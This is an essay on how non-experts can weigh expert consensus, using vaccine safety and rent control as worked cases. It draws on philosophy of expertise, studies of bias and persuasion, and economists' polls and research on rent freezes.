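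Politics therefore seems to affect the size of the effects economists report more than whether they think those effects exist. Jelveh and colleagues note that even conservative authors found that high earners respond only a little to taxes. Economics is also more politically mixed than neighbouring fields. The same paper cites a 2005 study of Californian voter registrations that found 2.8 Democrats for each Republican in economics, against 44 in sociology.

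A layperson should discount a consensus for political bias more when it suits the experts' own politics. Economists are mostly liberal, and their vote against the rent freeze did not suit their politics, but the shift in their views on the minimum wage did. A conservative therefore has some reason to be cautious about that shift. Newer research could explain it equally well, though, so it is reasonable to be somewhat less sure of the newer view without assuming that the older one was right.

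Economists' loyalty to their theory may sometimes matter more than party loyalty. David Card, whose study of New Jersey helped start the dispute over the minimum wage, said in a 2006 interview that the work had lost him many friends, some of whom thought he had betrayed economics. Ruth could reasonably suspect that economists face similar pressure over rent control.

### Politics and money in medicine

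Doctors' judgments can also vary with their politics. Eitan Hersh and Matthew Goldenberg (2016) matched American primary care doctors to voter registration records and asked a sample of them about nine imaginary patients. Democratic and Republican doctors gave similar answers on six cases but differed on the three involving marijuana, abortion and guns in the home. Republicans were more concerned about the marijuana and the abortions, and Democrats about the guns.

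Hersh and Goldenberg surveyed only a few hundred doctors, but their result suggests a sensible way to limit distrust. A patient has some reason to ask for a second opinion when her doctor's advice touches on a political dispute, but little reason to worry about the doctor's party when she has a broken wrist. Childhood vaccines have become more political since their survey, so Martin might reasonably want evidence from researchers outside the American dispute. The Danish studies of MMR and autism provide it, because the researchers had no stake in which American party was right.

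Funding has a clearer effect on expert claims than party affiliation does. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on drugs and medical devices for Cochrane and found that company-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies. If 50 of every 100 studies without company funding favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would. Company-funded papers were also less likely to reach conclusions that matched their results.

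Companies can get the answer they want without faking data. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and in 90% of those paid for by a manufacturer, the sponsor's drug came out ahead. Several drugs therefore beat a rival in one trial and lost to it in another, depending on who paid. To favour its own drug, a company can choose a weak dose of the rival or measure the outcome on which its own drug does best.

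A reader should discount such a trial heavily if it is the only evidence that one drug is better than another, and less heavily if people with different interests reach the same result. The Danish health ministry and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a company known for diabetes drugs, paid for the largest study of MMR and autism, and neither sells the vaccine.

Economists also have conflicts of interest. Jelveh and colleagues cite work by Luigi Zingales showing that Clark Center panel members who sat on company boards were more likely to deny that chief executives are paid more than they contribute. Ruth could look for similar interests among the economists who voted on the freeze, since the panel's members are named.

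### Messages meant to change behaviour

Public-health officials want to influence what people do as well as what they believe, and the two aims can conflict. On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect ordinary people from the coronavirus and that health workers might run out. Five weeks later the CDC advised everyone to cover their faces in public. The evidence had changed somewhat, since researchers had learned that people without symptoms could spread the virus. But saving masks for hospitals was a judgement about priorities, which Adams presented alongside a flat statement of fact.

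Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, gave a clearer example that December. He told the *New York Times* that he had raised his public estimate of how many people needed immunity to stop the epidemic partly because of new science and partly because polls showed that more Americans were willing to be vaccinated. Listeners may have taken the earlier figure as his best estimate, but he had adjusted it for its likely effect on them.

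These episodes justify distrust of simple public messages from officials who want people to do something. They are a much weaker reason to doubt published research. Nobody could adjust the Danish registers to suit an American vaccination campaign, and the researchers' comparison did not rely on officials' messages. Martin should therefore consult the studies, or a doctor who knows them, rather than rely on the slogan.

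### When is the evidence enough?

Even a scientist with no political or financial interests has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision involves values, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a manufacturer should be more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

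Suppose p is the probability that a vaccine does serious harm. Let m be how bad it is to keep a harmful vaccine, and f how bad it is to withdraw a harmless one. Withdrawing the vaccine is the better choice if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, which means p is greater than f / (f + m). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If keeping a harmful vaccine is nine times as bad as withdrawing a harmless one, the threshold is 10%.

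The RotaShield case shows how much the consequences of a decision matter. Rotavirus killed a few dozen American children a year but several hundred thousand worldwide, mostly in poor countries. Withdrawing the vaccine over a risk of about one bowel blockage in 10,000 infants made sense in the United States. The same evidence could have supported the opposite decision in a country where many more babies would have died of the disease without the vaccine.

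Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. This is good advice, and it fits the case for conditional claims. But it does not remove values completely, because researchers make choices before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas (2000) gives the example of pathologists who examined slides of rat livers to find out whether the chemical dioxin caused cancer. Experts who looked at the same slides in different years counted different numbers of tumours. In a borderline case, a pathologist's reasons for counting a growth can depend on whether they worry more about missing a danger or about needless regulation.

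Polls of experts involve the same kind of choice. Two economists might each be 70% sure that a rent freeze would not make affordable housing more available, yet one could vote "disagree" and the other "uncertain". Likewise, the statement that vaccines do not cause autism relies on a judgement that any effect too small for the studies to detect is small enough to ignore.

Inductive risk gives a layperson grounds to set her own threshold for acting, but not to choose her own probability. Suppose Martin thinks that wrongly trusting MMR would be ten times as bad as wrongly refusing it. By the formula, he should refuse only if the chance that it causes autism at a rate that matters is above 9%, and studies of more than a million children put the chance far below that. His ratio is also hard to defend, since measles kills between one and three of every 1,000 children who catch it.

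Ruth's threshold may help her more. If she thinks it is far worse for tenants to lose their homes than for newcomers to pay higher rents, she could favour a freeze while believing the economists are probably right about supply. She would then need to argue to her friend why present tenants should come first, but she could stop disputing the poll.

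## How a non-expert can judge experts

Ruth can decide for herself how much present tenants matter, but she needs an expert to tell her how a rent freeze would affect the supply of homes. Martin needs one to tell him what the MMR vaccine does. Both can find people with doctorates on either side of their question. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which experts to believe the novice/expert problem. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson might use, and most later work starts from that list.

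### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A layperson can listen to the experts' arguments. Goldman separates statements she can check from those only specialists can check, and most steps in a technical argument are of the second kind. She can still see whether each expert rebuts the other's points. If one always does and the other never does, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first knows more. He warns that polish is easy to mistake for this sign, since a coached witness also answers quickly and smoothly. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He expects well-prepared debaters, including those an industry has hired, to outshine genuine experts unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Martin would therefore learn very little about vaccines from a televised debate between a vaccine researcher and a practised campaigner.

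Agreement among experts is easier to look up, as Ruth's friend did. But the number who agree matters only if they are partly independent, and Levy explains why an outsider can seldom tell whether they are. Scientists routinely depend on one another, as the physicists in Hardwig's example did, and a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. Some dependence is healthy, and the right amount differs from field to field. Anyone who dislikes a consensus can therefore call it groupthink, and a layperson will struggle to show otherwise.

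Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners award degrees to people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider basic. A degree is therefore evidence of expertise only to the extent that the discipline is sound. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite their many qualifications. Ruth can tell from a doctorate that someone is an economist, but not whether economists know what rent freezes do.

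Experts' interests and biases are often the easiest things to find out about them. A witness who regularly testifies for the defence has a financial reason to keep helping it. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. If researchers competing for money habitually oversold their results to outsiders, for instance, colleagues would confirm one another's exaggerations. Levy adds that both sides of a dispute can accuse each other of bias. Climate scientists point to the oil companies' money, and sceptics reply that climate scientists live on grants. Bias can also mislead without any false statement, as when tobacco companies paid for research on real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

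Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. For example, only people with specialist knowledge can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right must have knowledge that others lack, and a layperson can discover this without acquiring the knowledge herself. She can then place some trust in the people this expert has trained or recommends.

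Most experts' track records are hard to check. Levy's example is a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. You can tell that the new ones work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, the parents of a healthy vaccinated child cannot tell whether she would otherwise have caught measles. In economics, even specialists may disagree about the past. Levy cites one estimate of at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America after the 2008 recession and another of more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Other research finds that total death rates tend to fall in recessions. If researchers cannot agree on whether a recession killed people, a layperson cannot easily judge anyone's predictions about it.

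### Anderson's criteria and the Ebola trials in Ghana

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more hopeful. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and internet access can judge scientists by their competence, honesty and responsiveness to evidence, and then find out whether the trustworthy ones agree.

She ranks people by their competence in a field. Laypeople come lowest, followed by science graduates and professionals from distant specialities, then scientists from other fields, and then scientists with a neighbouring skill, such as statisticians. Above them come people with a doctorate in the field, active researchers in it, researchers whose findings others build on, and finally its leaders. A layperson should give more weight to people who rank higher. Signs of dishonesty include undisclosed conflicts of interest, plagiarism, invented data and a habit of misrepresenting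 opponents. Scientists show that they are unresponsive to evidence if they avoid peer review, refuse to share data without good reason, or announce results to the press before colleagues have seen them.

They also show it by repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. In Anderson's example, a man who denies evolution says there are no fossils showing one species turning into another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossil whales in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The man repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who knows no biology can see that he has not answered the palaeontologist. But Anderson concedes that if he had said two of the animals were reptiles, he would have given the right sort of answer, and the listener could not have told that it was false. Her test therefore doesn't help a layperson spot people who invent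 replies to objections.

Andrew Wakefield would have failed some of these tests in 1998, since anyone could have noticed that his advice to reporters went beyond his paper. But his payment from a lawyer became public only years later, so the tests work better on old disputes than on new ones.

Events in Ghana show how hard it can be for a non-expert to judge experts. In 2015, researchers planned to test two Ebola vaccines there, although the country had recorded no cases. The Food and Drugs Authority, the national regulator, approved the trials. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, objected that the country was not ready and questioned the inclusion of children. Newspapers complained that nobody had told the public, a rumour spread that the trials would bring in the virus, and parliament suspended the trials. Parliament allowed them five months later, but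 they had lost momentum and never took place.

Someone living in Hohoe, where researchers planned to run the trials, could hardly have used Anderson's ladder. The regulator had the more relevant job, but the academy also had members who understood clinical trials. Both issued statements as institutions, so there were no individual qualifications to look up. Little of the relevant information was online, and many people in rural areas relied on the radio, their neighbours and traditional leaders. Anderson sensibly advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree, but that would not have told anyone whether to volunteer.

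The Ghanaian case is strong evidence against Anderson's claim that the checks are easy. It is weaker evidence against the checks themselves, because they would have been far more useful if the scientists and journalists had published the names, qualifications and funding of the people who assessed the trials. American parents can apply the checks more easily in the dispute over their own country's vaccine schedule, because they can look up the committee members' names and training.

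### Fields with a visible test of success

Laypeople can check some fields much more easily than others. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if the average adult can see whether its experts succeed. Few of us understand aeronautical engineering, but planes rarely crash, so we have reason to trust the engineers and the licences they give one another. In a "subtle" field, only experts can tell good results from bad. Nguyen, for example, cannot distinguish a good proof in number theory from machine-made nonsense.

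A subtle field can gain credibility from an obvious one that depends on it. Hardly anyone can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field that is both subtle and unconnected a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise experts. The likeliest examples are morality and art, and Nguyen tentatively adds macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. In such a field, a person with mistaken views may choose advisers who share the mistake, and their advice will then strengthen it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that even a careful and sincere person can fall into one.

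Nguyen does not classify vaccine science or microeconomics, the study of how people and firms respond to prices and rules. Neither is easy to classify, because laypeople can check only some of the claims that specialists in each field make.

| Claim | What a layperson can see | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The measles vaccine prevents measles | Cases collapse once a country vaccinates, and outbreaks mostly strike the unvaccinated | Obvious |
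| MMR does not cause autism | Nothing directly, but similar specialists caught RotaShield's rare harm | Subtle, with a good link to something visible |
| Economists can design a better way to match kidney donors with patients | Patients receive transplants | Obvious |
| A rent freeze reduces the supply of homes | Lower rents for present tenants, but not the homes that nobody builds | Subtle, with a weak link |
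| A recession will begin next year | Whether it begins | Obvious, and forecasters do badly |

Vaccine science does well on this scale. Before 1963, when the United States licensed its first measles vaccine, several million Americans caught the disease each year. By 2000 the country had stopped the disease's continuous spread. Martin can see this change without putting much trust in anyone's statistics. He cannot check his worry about autism the same way, because one child's diagnosis does not reveal its cause, but the researchers who deny the link belong to a field that has passed a visible test.

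Microeconomists have visible successes too. Alvin Roth and colleagues designed kidney exchanges for patients whose willing donors are incompatible, and thousands of people have received transplants as a result. This gives Ruth some reason to respect economists' reasoning about incentives, though matching kidneys is very different from regulating rents. Her own experience of regulated rents is also one-sided, because she knows two tenants who kept their homes but can't know the people who would have lived in flats that nobody built.

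Nguyen's suggestion about macroeconomics fits theories of the economy better than forecasts. Anyone can check whether a predicted recession arrived, and forecasters have missed most recessions. A layperson who gives little weight to next year's growth forecast is therefore using the evidence Goldman recommends. But that evidence, like Ruth's appeal to 2008, has little bearing on rent control.

### The case for giving up the search

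Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to teach laypeople how to choose between experts. To use Goldman's criteria properly, laypeople would need to know how much independence is normal in a field, which incentives distort it and which past successes are relevant. Only specialists know these things. Laypeople who judge these things resemble the experts Ballantyne describes, who judge questions outside their own fields, and Levy considers the laypeople at least as unreliable.

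Levy accepts that people use the criteria, and thinks people on every side do. A Fox News viewer who hears a climate sceptic introduced as a professor responds sensibly to a sign of expertise, and so does a *New York Times* reader who sees a mainstream climate scientist quoted. They reach different beliefs because they began by trusting different institutions. He thinks the criteria let people extend trust from familiar sources to new ones but cannot show whether the familiar sources deserved it, so someone who starts with bad sources can check credentials carefully and still go wrong.

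Levy would rather improve the conditions in which people choose whom to trust. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers, governments and traders developed substitutes for personal reputation, such as trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans. He admits this would be hard to do without giving governments or companies too much power.

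His argument is convincing for long disputes in which both sides have money and qualified supporters. He notes that if a simple check could have settled such a dispute, people would probably have used it already. But some checks need little prior trust. Both sides of the vaccine dispute can agree that Wakefield's paper described 12 children and had no comparison group. Most people's trust also isn't confined to one side. If Martin distrusts the health agencies but trusts the nurse who looked after his mother, he can ask her what she did about her own children's vaccinations. Levy would call this extending trust, but it can still improve Martin's beliefs. Better institutions might eventually help people like him, but he has to decide about his children now.

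### Credentialed dissenters

Nearly every long dispute has qualified people on the unpopular side. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, publicly supported climate scepticism. *Misplaced trust in expertise* discusses several such people from the COVID-19 pandemic. Robert Malone did pioneering research on mRNA vaccines and later misreported data on their side effects. Luc Montagnier shared a Nobel Prize in 2008 and later made wild claims about homeopathy and vaccines. Michael Yeadon, once a vice president at the drug company Pfizer, described the vaccines as an attempt at mass depopulation.

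Rogue experts, as the paper calls them, have real competence, unlike Del Bigtree, a television producer without medical training who made a film promoting Wakefield's claims. They also speak within their own field, unlike an engineer who recommends vitamin C for COVID-19. Their qualifications hold up when checked, so many people who reject a medical consensus do so because they trust an expert.

Experts can disagree with their colleagues without being rogues. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars. The lines were an illusion, but reporting them was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell then announced that intelligent aliens had dug canals there, a claim that other astronomers recognised as unsupported. The paper counts Lowell as a rogue expert and Schiaparelli as an honest one, although both were wrong, because only Lowell claimed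 far more certainty than his evidence allowed. By the same standard, a doctor who says that a drug deserves another trial despite poor results so far is an honest dissenter, while one who calls it a proven cure, leaves out the unfavourable trials and cites retracted papers is a rogue.

A layperson can look for these signs, and sometimes for findings of misconduct. The paper acknowledges that a determined believer can explain them away, for instance by claiming that the authorities punished the dissenter for telling the truth.

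The number of experts on each side is harder to explain away. Suppose 10,000 scientists are qualified to judge a claim, and 2% of them would reject it if it were true and 20% if it were false. There would be 200 dissenters in the first case and 2,000 in the second. A podcast host could easily find one either way, so the interview gives Martin almost no evidence. If he had picked a scientist at random and she had rejected the claim, the odds against it would have risen tenfold. Similarly, a tenants' campaign could truthfully quote a distinguished economist in favour of the freeze, because three panel members took that view, so Ruth needs to know that they were three out of 41.

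### How people choose in practice

In *The Expert and the Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues tested whether people recognise good economic advice when they have only the advice to go on. The participants were 272 students at two British universities, more than a third of them studying economics. Each answered 11 multiple-choice questions on economic policy for which at least 70% of a sample of academic economists had chosen the same answer. After each question, the participants saw the answers of two computerised advisers. The "expert" was right 85% of the time on average (70% in a few sessions). The "charlatan" always gave the answer most popular with laypeople in an earlier test, and was right on six of the 11. Participants knew how accurate the two advisers were, but not which was which. They then chose one to answer all the questions again on their behalf, and most of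 them earned money for correct answers.

Only 15% chose the expert. The researchers told a second group exactly how the charlatan picked its answers, and about 28% of that group chose the expert. The difference could have been due to chance.

The second group had enough information to do better. Laypeople in the earlier test had given the most popular answer 63% of the time, so a typical participant could expect to agree with the charlatan on about 63% of questions. Participants were right about 47% of the time. Assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, such a person would agree with the expert much less often:

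0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.43

The adviser who agreed less with a participant was therefore probably the expert. Most participants picked the one who agreed with them more, which is how an echo chamber begins in Nguyen's account.

The researchers next let participants see the correct answer after each question and switch advisers whenever they liked. After all 11 questions, 46% of the first group and 52% of the second were using the expert, whereas ideal reasoners would have done so in 70% to 75% of cases. Participants were slow to revise a first impression even when they could see an adviser's track record, which Goldman considers the best evidence. But the advisers had no names, degrees or colleagues. In ordinary life, credentials would have helped participants, which is a reason to keep using them despite the rogue experts.

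Other researchers have measured how many people change their minds when told what experts think. *I know best* (Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva, 2024) asked 3,000 Americans in November 2020 to predict whether unemployment and inflation would rise or fall, with $10 for a correct answer if the researchers drew their entry. Some participants could choose in advance to switch if at least 90% of a group of professional economists predicted the opposite. The economists worked at institutions such as the Federal Reserve and faced the same question with the same reward, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. Only 24% agreed to switch on unemployment and 34% on inflation. Between 14% and 16% agreed to switch when the majority consisted of other participants of a similar age.

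Most people with little confidence in their own prediction still refused to switch to the economists' one. Almost half of the young, highly educated participants who leaned Democratic followed the economists on inflation, compared with 18% of the older, less educated participants who leaned Republican. People who ignored the economists were also less willing to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Some of the public therefore seems to distrust experts in general, unlike Ruth and Martin, who trust one field and doubt another. Forecasting is economists' weakest subject, so the same people might be more willing to follow them on rents or tariffs.

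In a survey experiment, the political scientists Christopher Johnston and Andrew Ballard (2016) told some Americans where economists stood on several policy issues. Opinions moved towards the economists' views on technical questions, but much less on issues with strong political symbolism, where people tended to doubt the economists' expertise.

European responses were similarly uneven. Michael Weber, Luigi Guiso and Sebastian Link asked Europeans about subjects such as immigration, competition with China and the retirement age, then told them what the Clark Center's European panel thought. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reported the early results in 2020. Lay opinion was closer to expert opinion than in the United States, but learning the experts' views rarely changed it. People interested in economics or public policy were more likely to move towards the panel's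 view, while those without that interest, or who already distrusted academics, moved away from it. These opposite shifts partly cancel out in an average.

Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022) had more success with vaccines. They surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the approved COVID-19 vaccines. They also surveyed 2,101 members of the public, 90% of whom underestimated that figure. The most common guess was 50%. In spring 2021 the researchers told a random part of the public sample the true figure, and followed everyone in the sample for nine months. The vaccination rate was about four percentage points higher in the informed group, and the difference lasted.

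### Why consensus messages may work better for vaccines

The contrast between the Czech and American results is smaller than it looks. Two of the three messages Sapienza and Zingales tested on Americans moved opinion towards economists by three to five points, similar to the Czech effect, though the third backfired. The Czech message also changed behaviour over many months, whereas the American messages changed immediate answers to a survey. None of these experiments tested both kinds of message on the same people, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork.

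The simplest explanation is that the Czech message corrected people's mistaken belief that doctors were divided, which may have come from news reports giving both sides similar attention. The message was also directly relevant to a decision each person had to make. A doctor's trust in a vaccine more or less answers the patient's question, whereas an economist's support for a carbon tax does not settle whether the government would return the money, which many Americans doubted.

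People also judge whether a source means them well. De Cruz (2020), in *Believing to belong*, reviews research showing that even toddlers prefer to learn from people they know and people who have been accurate before. Most adults have met a doctor who tried to help them, but few have met an economist. The American ratings described earlier fit this, since respondents thought economists nearly as competent as immunologists but noticeably less moral. News that economists agree may make them seem more competent without making them seem kinder. Suspicion of their motives cannot fully explain why people reject their views, because Agranov and colleagues removed any reason for it and most participants still ignored the economists.

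De Cruz adds that people sometimes accept a belief to belong to a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched another, after actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. About a quarter always went along with the actors, a quarter never did, and the rest varied. Interviews afterwards showed that those who went along had usually seen the lines correctly. If opposing a policy signals loyalty to a party, news of a consensus gives people a reason to change their minds, but doing so would still hurt their standing in the party. This fits Johnston and Ballard's finding about symbolic issues.

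The advantage of vaccines may not last. Republicans were once as likely as Democrats to accept climate change, but by 2018, 35% of them thought people were causing global warming, compared with 89% of Democrats. American politicians now argue about childhood vaccines in a similar way, so a message that worked on Czechs in 2021 might do much less for American parents today.

### Checks a layperson can make

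None of these checks requires training in the field, and each takes an hour or less.

- **Look for the share of experts, not the most impressive one.** A Nobel laureate on a podcast is almost no evidence, because any large profession has some dissenters. If nobody has polled the field, look for statements by professional bodies in several countries.
- **Ask whether you would notice if the experts were wrong.** You would notice if planes crashed or measles vaccines stopped working. If you would not notice, as with a small effect on housing supply, look for a related claim by the same specialists that you can check.
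- **Match the track record to the claim.** Missed recessions are a reason to doubt the next growth forecast. They say little about rent control.
- **Find out who paid, and whether anyone with the opposite interest agrees.** Sponsors can choose which true results to pay for, so agreement between rivals is worth more than a declaration of honesty.
- **Compare what the expert tells the public with what the expert published.** Wakefield's advice to reporters went beyond his own paper, and Lowell's canals went beyond anything he could see.
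- **Write down your own opinion before choosing whom to believe.** If your preferred adviser is simply the one who agrees with you, remember that 85% of the first group of British students chose theirs in much the same way, and chose the charlatan.
- **Take the remaining doubts to someone you already trust who knows the field.** Judging whether a whole discipline is too conformist is a job for people inside it, and a doctor, a nurse or a local university's economics department may be willing to answer a specific question.

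## Does trusting one field commit you to trusting another?

A critic can turn Ruth's two opinions into a formal charge of inconsistency:

1. Ruth accepts that vaccines do not cause autism because the experts agree.
2. Economists agree as strongly that a rent freeze would not make affordable homes easier to find.
3. Ruth knows of no difference that makes the economists' agreement weaker evidence.
4. So she should accept what economists say about the freeze, or give up her belief about vaccines.

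Martin faces the same argument, starting from tariffs and ending with vaccines.

### Where the argument can fail

Ruth could reply that agreement was never her only reason. She knows that measles became rare after vaccination, and she may have heard how Danish researchers compared hundreds of thousands of children. But the decline of measles shows only that the vaccine prevents measles. If she relies on the Danish comparisons, she trusts the experts partly because of how they reached their view. That is a better reason than agreement alone, but it commits her to finding out how economists reached their view before she dismisses it.

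She could also deny that economists agree as strongly. Research on vaccine safety is a speciality within medicine, whereas economics is a whole discipline that covers everything from auctions to inflation. Comparing the two favours the vaccine researchers, just as comparing nutrition advice with auction theory would favour the economists. It is fairer to compare individual claims. On the freeze, 78% of the Clark Center panel took the majority side, well short of the near-unanimity on MMR and autism. The critic could switch to tariffs, where agreement is about 95%, but that works against Ruth only if she rejects what economists say about tariffs. Still, although she can be less sure of the economists than of the vaccine researchers, she can't justifiably ignore a majority as large as the 32 votes to three on the freeze.

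Her best reply is that economists are more likely than vaccine researchers to agree on something false, because they cannot run trials of rent freezes and most of them learned the same simple model. The critic can accept this and ask how much it matters. If vaccine researchers would agree on a false claim 2% of the time and economists 30% of the time, agreement could still raise Ruth's confidence from 50% to 77% for a claim about rents, compared with 98% for one about vaccines.

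The conclusion that Ruth must accept or reject both fields also leaves out degrees of confidence. She can be nearly certain about vaccines and fairly confident about rents. And the argument gives her no reason to revise one belief rather than the other. She could make herself consistent by doubting the vaccine research, but she would then be wrong about vaccines.

None of these objections refutes the weaker principle that a difference in confidence needs a matching difference in evidence. Ruth could defend being 98% sure of the vaccine researchers' claim and 77% sure of the economists' claim. But she is almost certain that the vaccine researchers are right and fairly sure that the economists are wrong, and the differences she has named don't justify a gap that wide.

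### What economists agree on about rent control

The freeze poll is one of several. PolicyEd's *What do economists think of rent control?* reports the results of a 2012 Clark Center poll on existing local laws, and the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* describes a 2024 poll on President Biden's proposal to cap annual rent increases at 5% for landlords with more than 50 homes.

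| Poll | Statement, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AEA survey, 1990 | A ceiling on rents reduces the quantity and quality of housing | 93% agreed, some with a proviso |
| Clark Center, 2012 | Limits on rent increases in cities such as New York and San Francisco have improved the amount and quality of affordable rented housing | 95% disagreed, 1% agreed |
| Clark Center, 2024 | The 5% cap would substantially reduce the number of apartments to rent | 72% agreed, 7% disagreed |
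| Clark Center, 2024 | The 5% cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off | 74% disagreed, 2% agreed |
| Clark Center, New York freeze | The freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing | 78% disagreed, 7% agreed |

The 2024 figures give more weight to confident panel members, and the 2012 figures probably do too. American Experiment's *Rent control is a disastrous policy* gives 81% for the 2012 poll, which is probably the unweighted share of the whole panel, including members who did not answer.

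The Clark Center's *Rent Control* includes comments that economists made in 2012. Richard Thaler treated the answer as obvious, proposing that the next question should be whether the sun revolves around the earth. Others gave more qualified answers. Jonathan Levin of Stanford was sceptical of rent-control laws but said he didn't know enough about them to have a very informed view. David Cutler of Harvard suspected that zoning and building limits had mattered more. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale accepted that price controls discourage supply, but added that without them nobody outside the top 1% would be left in Manhattan.

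Campaigners often say these polls show economists agreeing to more than they did. The 1990 statement was about the quantity and quality of housing, but the magazine Governing reported it as showing that 93% of economists thought rent control was a serious mistake. An economist could accept the statement and still think rent control's benefits outweigh the harm to housing. Pinto and Peter (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, say economists agree that "even modest rent controls" would not help middle-income Americans. Their chart shows the 2012 question, which did not ask specifically about modest controls. The 2024 poll supports their claim better, though it asked about a single national cap with an odd cut-off at 50 homes.

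The term "rent control" covers several policies, and the homes they apply to vary from place to place (The Regulatory Review, *What to Do When the Rent is Too High?*, 2025). A law may freeze rents or allow yearly increases. It may exempt new buildings, or let the landlord set a new rent when a tenant leaves. Ruth should therefore check which policy the economists judged before she accepts or rejects their verdict on hers.

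### The argument about supply

The economists reason that if the law holds rent below what another tenant would pay, the owner earns less by letting the flat and has more reason to sell it to someone who will live there. They also expect developers who fear the same limits to build fewer flats to let. Owners spend less on repairs, and tenants keep cheap flats that no longer suit them, so fewer become vacant. Most of these effects appear slowly, but sitting tenants gain at once.

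*Economists Are Rethinking Rent Control*, a paper from the American advocacy group PolicyLink, objects that the textbook model assumes tenants can move easily. A local move costs around $2,000 on average and a long-distance one nearly $5,000, and moving may take people away from their jobs and their children's schools. A landlord who knows this can charge sitting tenants more than a competitive market would allow. A moderate limit might then lower rents without driving landlords away, much as a moderate minimum wage can raise pay without destroying jobs. This is the best theoretical case for Ruth's side. Economists took the same idea seriously about wages once they had data that fitted it, so whether they should do so about rents depends on the rent data.

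The San Francisco study is the best-known test. The 1994 law covered only small apartment buildings built before 1980 and left similar newer ones exempt. Nobody building in 1979 could have known that the date would matter fifteen years later, so the two groups make a reasonably fair comparison. In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) followed both groups of buildings and their residents. Besides the 15% fall in rented homes, they estimated that the lost supply raised rents across the city by 5.1%.

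San Francisco's law was fairly moderate. It let rents rise a little each year and let landlords charge a new tenant the market rate. Landlords still took homes off the rental market, so PolicyLink's argument does not hold for every moderate limit.

The 15% figure for lost rented flats deserves more trust than the 5.1% figure for higher rents. The researchers could see which buildings lost rented flats, but they couldn't see what rents in San Francisco would have been without the law. They had to calculate the effect on rents from an estimate of how strongly rents respond to supply. In a later version, they worded the result more cautiously, writing that the lost homes "likely drove up" market rents.

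One city with little spare land may not be typical. Kholodilin (2024) reviewed studies from many places in *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*. According to an account of the same title by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, 16 of the studies examined the supply of rented homes. Twelve found that rent control reduced it, three found no effect, and one unpublished study found an increase. If rent control had no effect and each study were equally likely to err in either direction, at least 12 of the 13 studies that found an effect would show a reduction only about once in 600 times.

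That calculation assumes that the studies are independent and that journals treat every result alike. Neither assumption is safe. For example, a study that found no harm might have been harder to publish. Counting studies also gives weak ones as much weight as strong ones. The review is still much better evidence than a poll, because Ruth can find out which cities the researchers studied and what they measured.

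### Supply, rents, security and fairness

Economists agree about some parts of rent control and disagree about others. They agree most that strict controls reduce the supply and quality of rented housing over time. The 2024 vote was less one-sided, though it concerned an unusual cap.

Economists also agree that rent controls lower rents for the tenants they cover. The National Association of Home Builders' *New Review Spotlights the Unintended Consequences of Rent Control* (2024) reports this finding from Kholodilin's review, and a builders' trade association has no reason to exaggerate that benefit. The review also finds higher rents in uncontrolled homes. This finding matters most to newcomers, but it is harder to establish because it depends on what rents would have been without controls.

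The evidence supports Ruth on tenants' security. The San Francisco tenants stayed in their homes longer, and fewer of them had to leave the city. Economists who oppose rent control usually accept this, and David Autor of MIT said in his 2012 comment that sitting tenants benefit. Longer stays can also be a drawback, because people who stay for cheap rent may be turning down a better job elsewhere.

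Economists have no consensus on fairness that Ruth could defer to. Diamond and colleagues put the cost of the higher rents in San Francisco at $2.9 billion and calculated that future residents would bear 42% of it, about $1.2 billion. People already living in the city gained overall. Whether that outcome is worthwhile depends on how much a city owes to people who have not yet arrived. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, recommends adopting a policy only if its total benefits exceed its total costs. That rule gives a landlord's dollar the same weight as a poor tenant's, so Ruth may reject it without disputing any of the figures.

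### Comparing the claims

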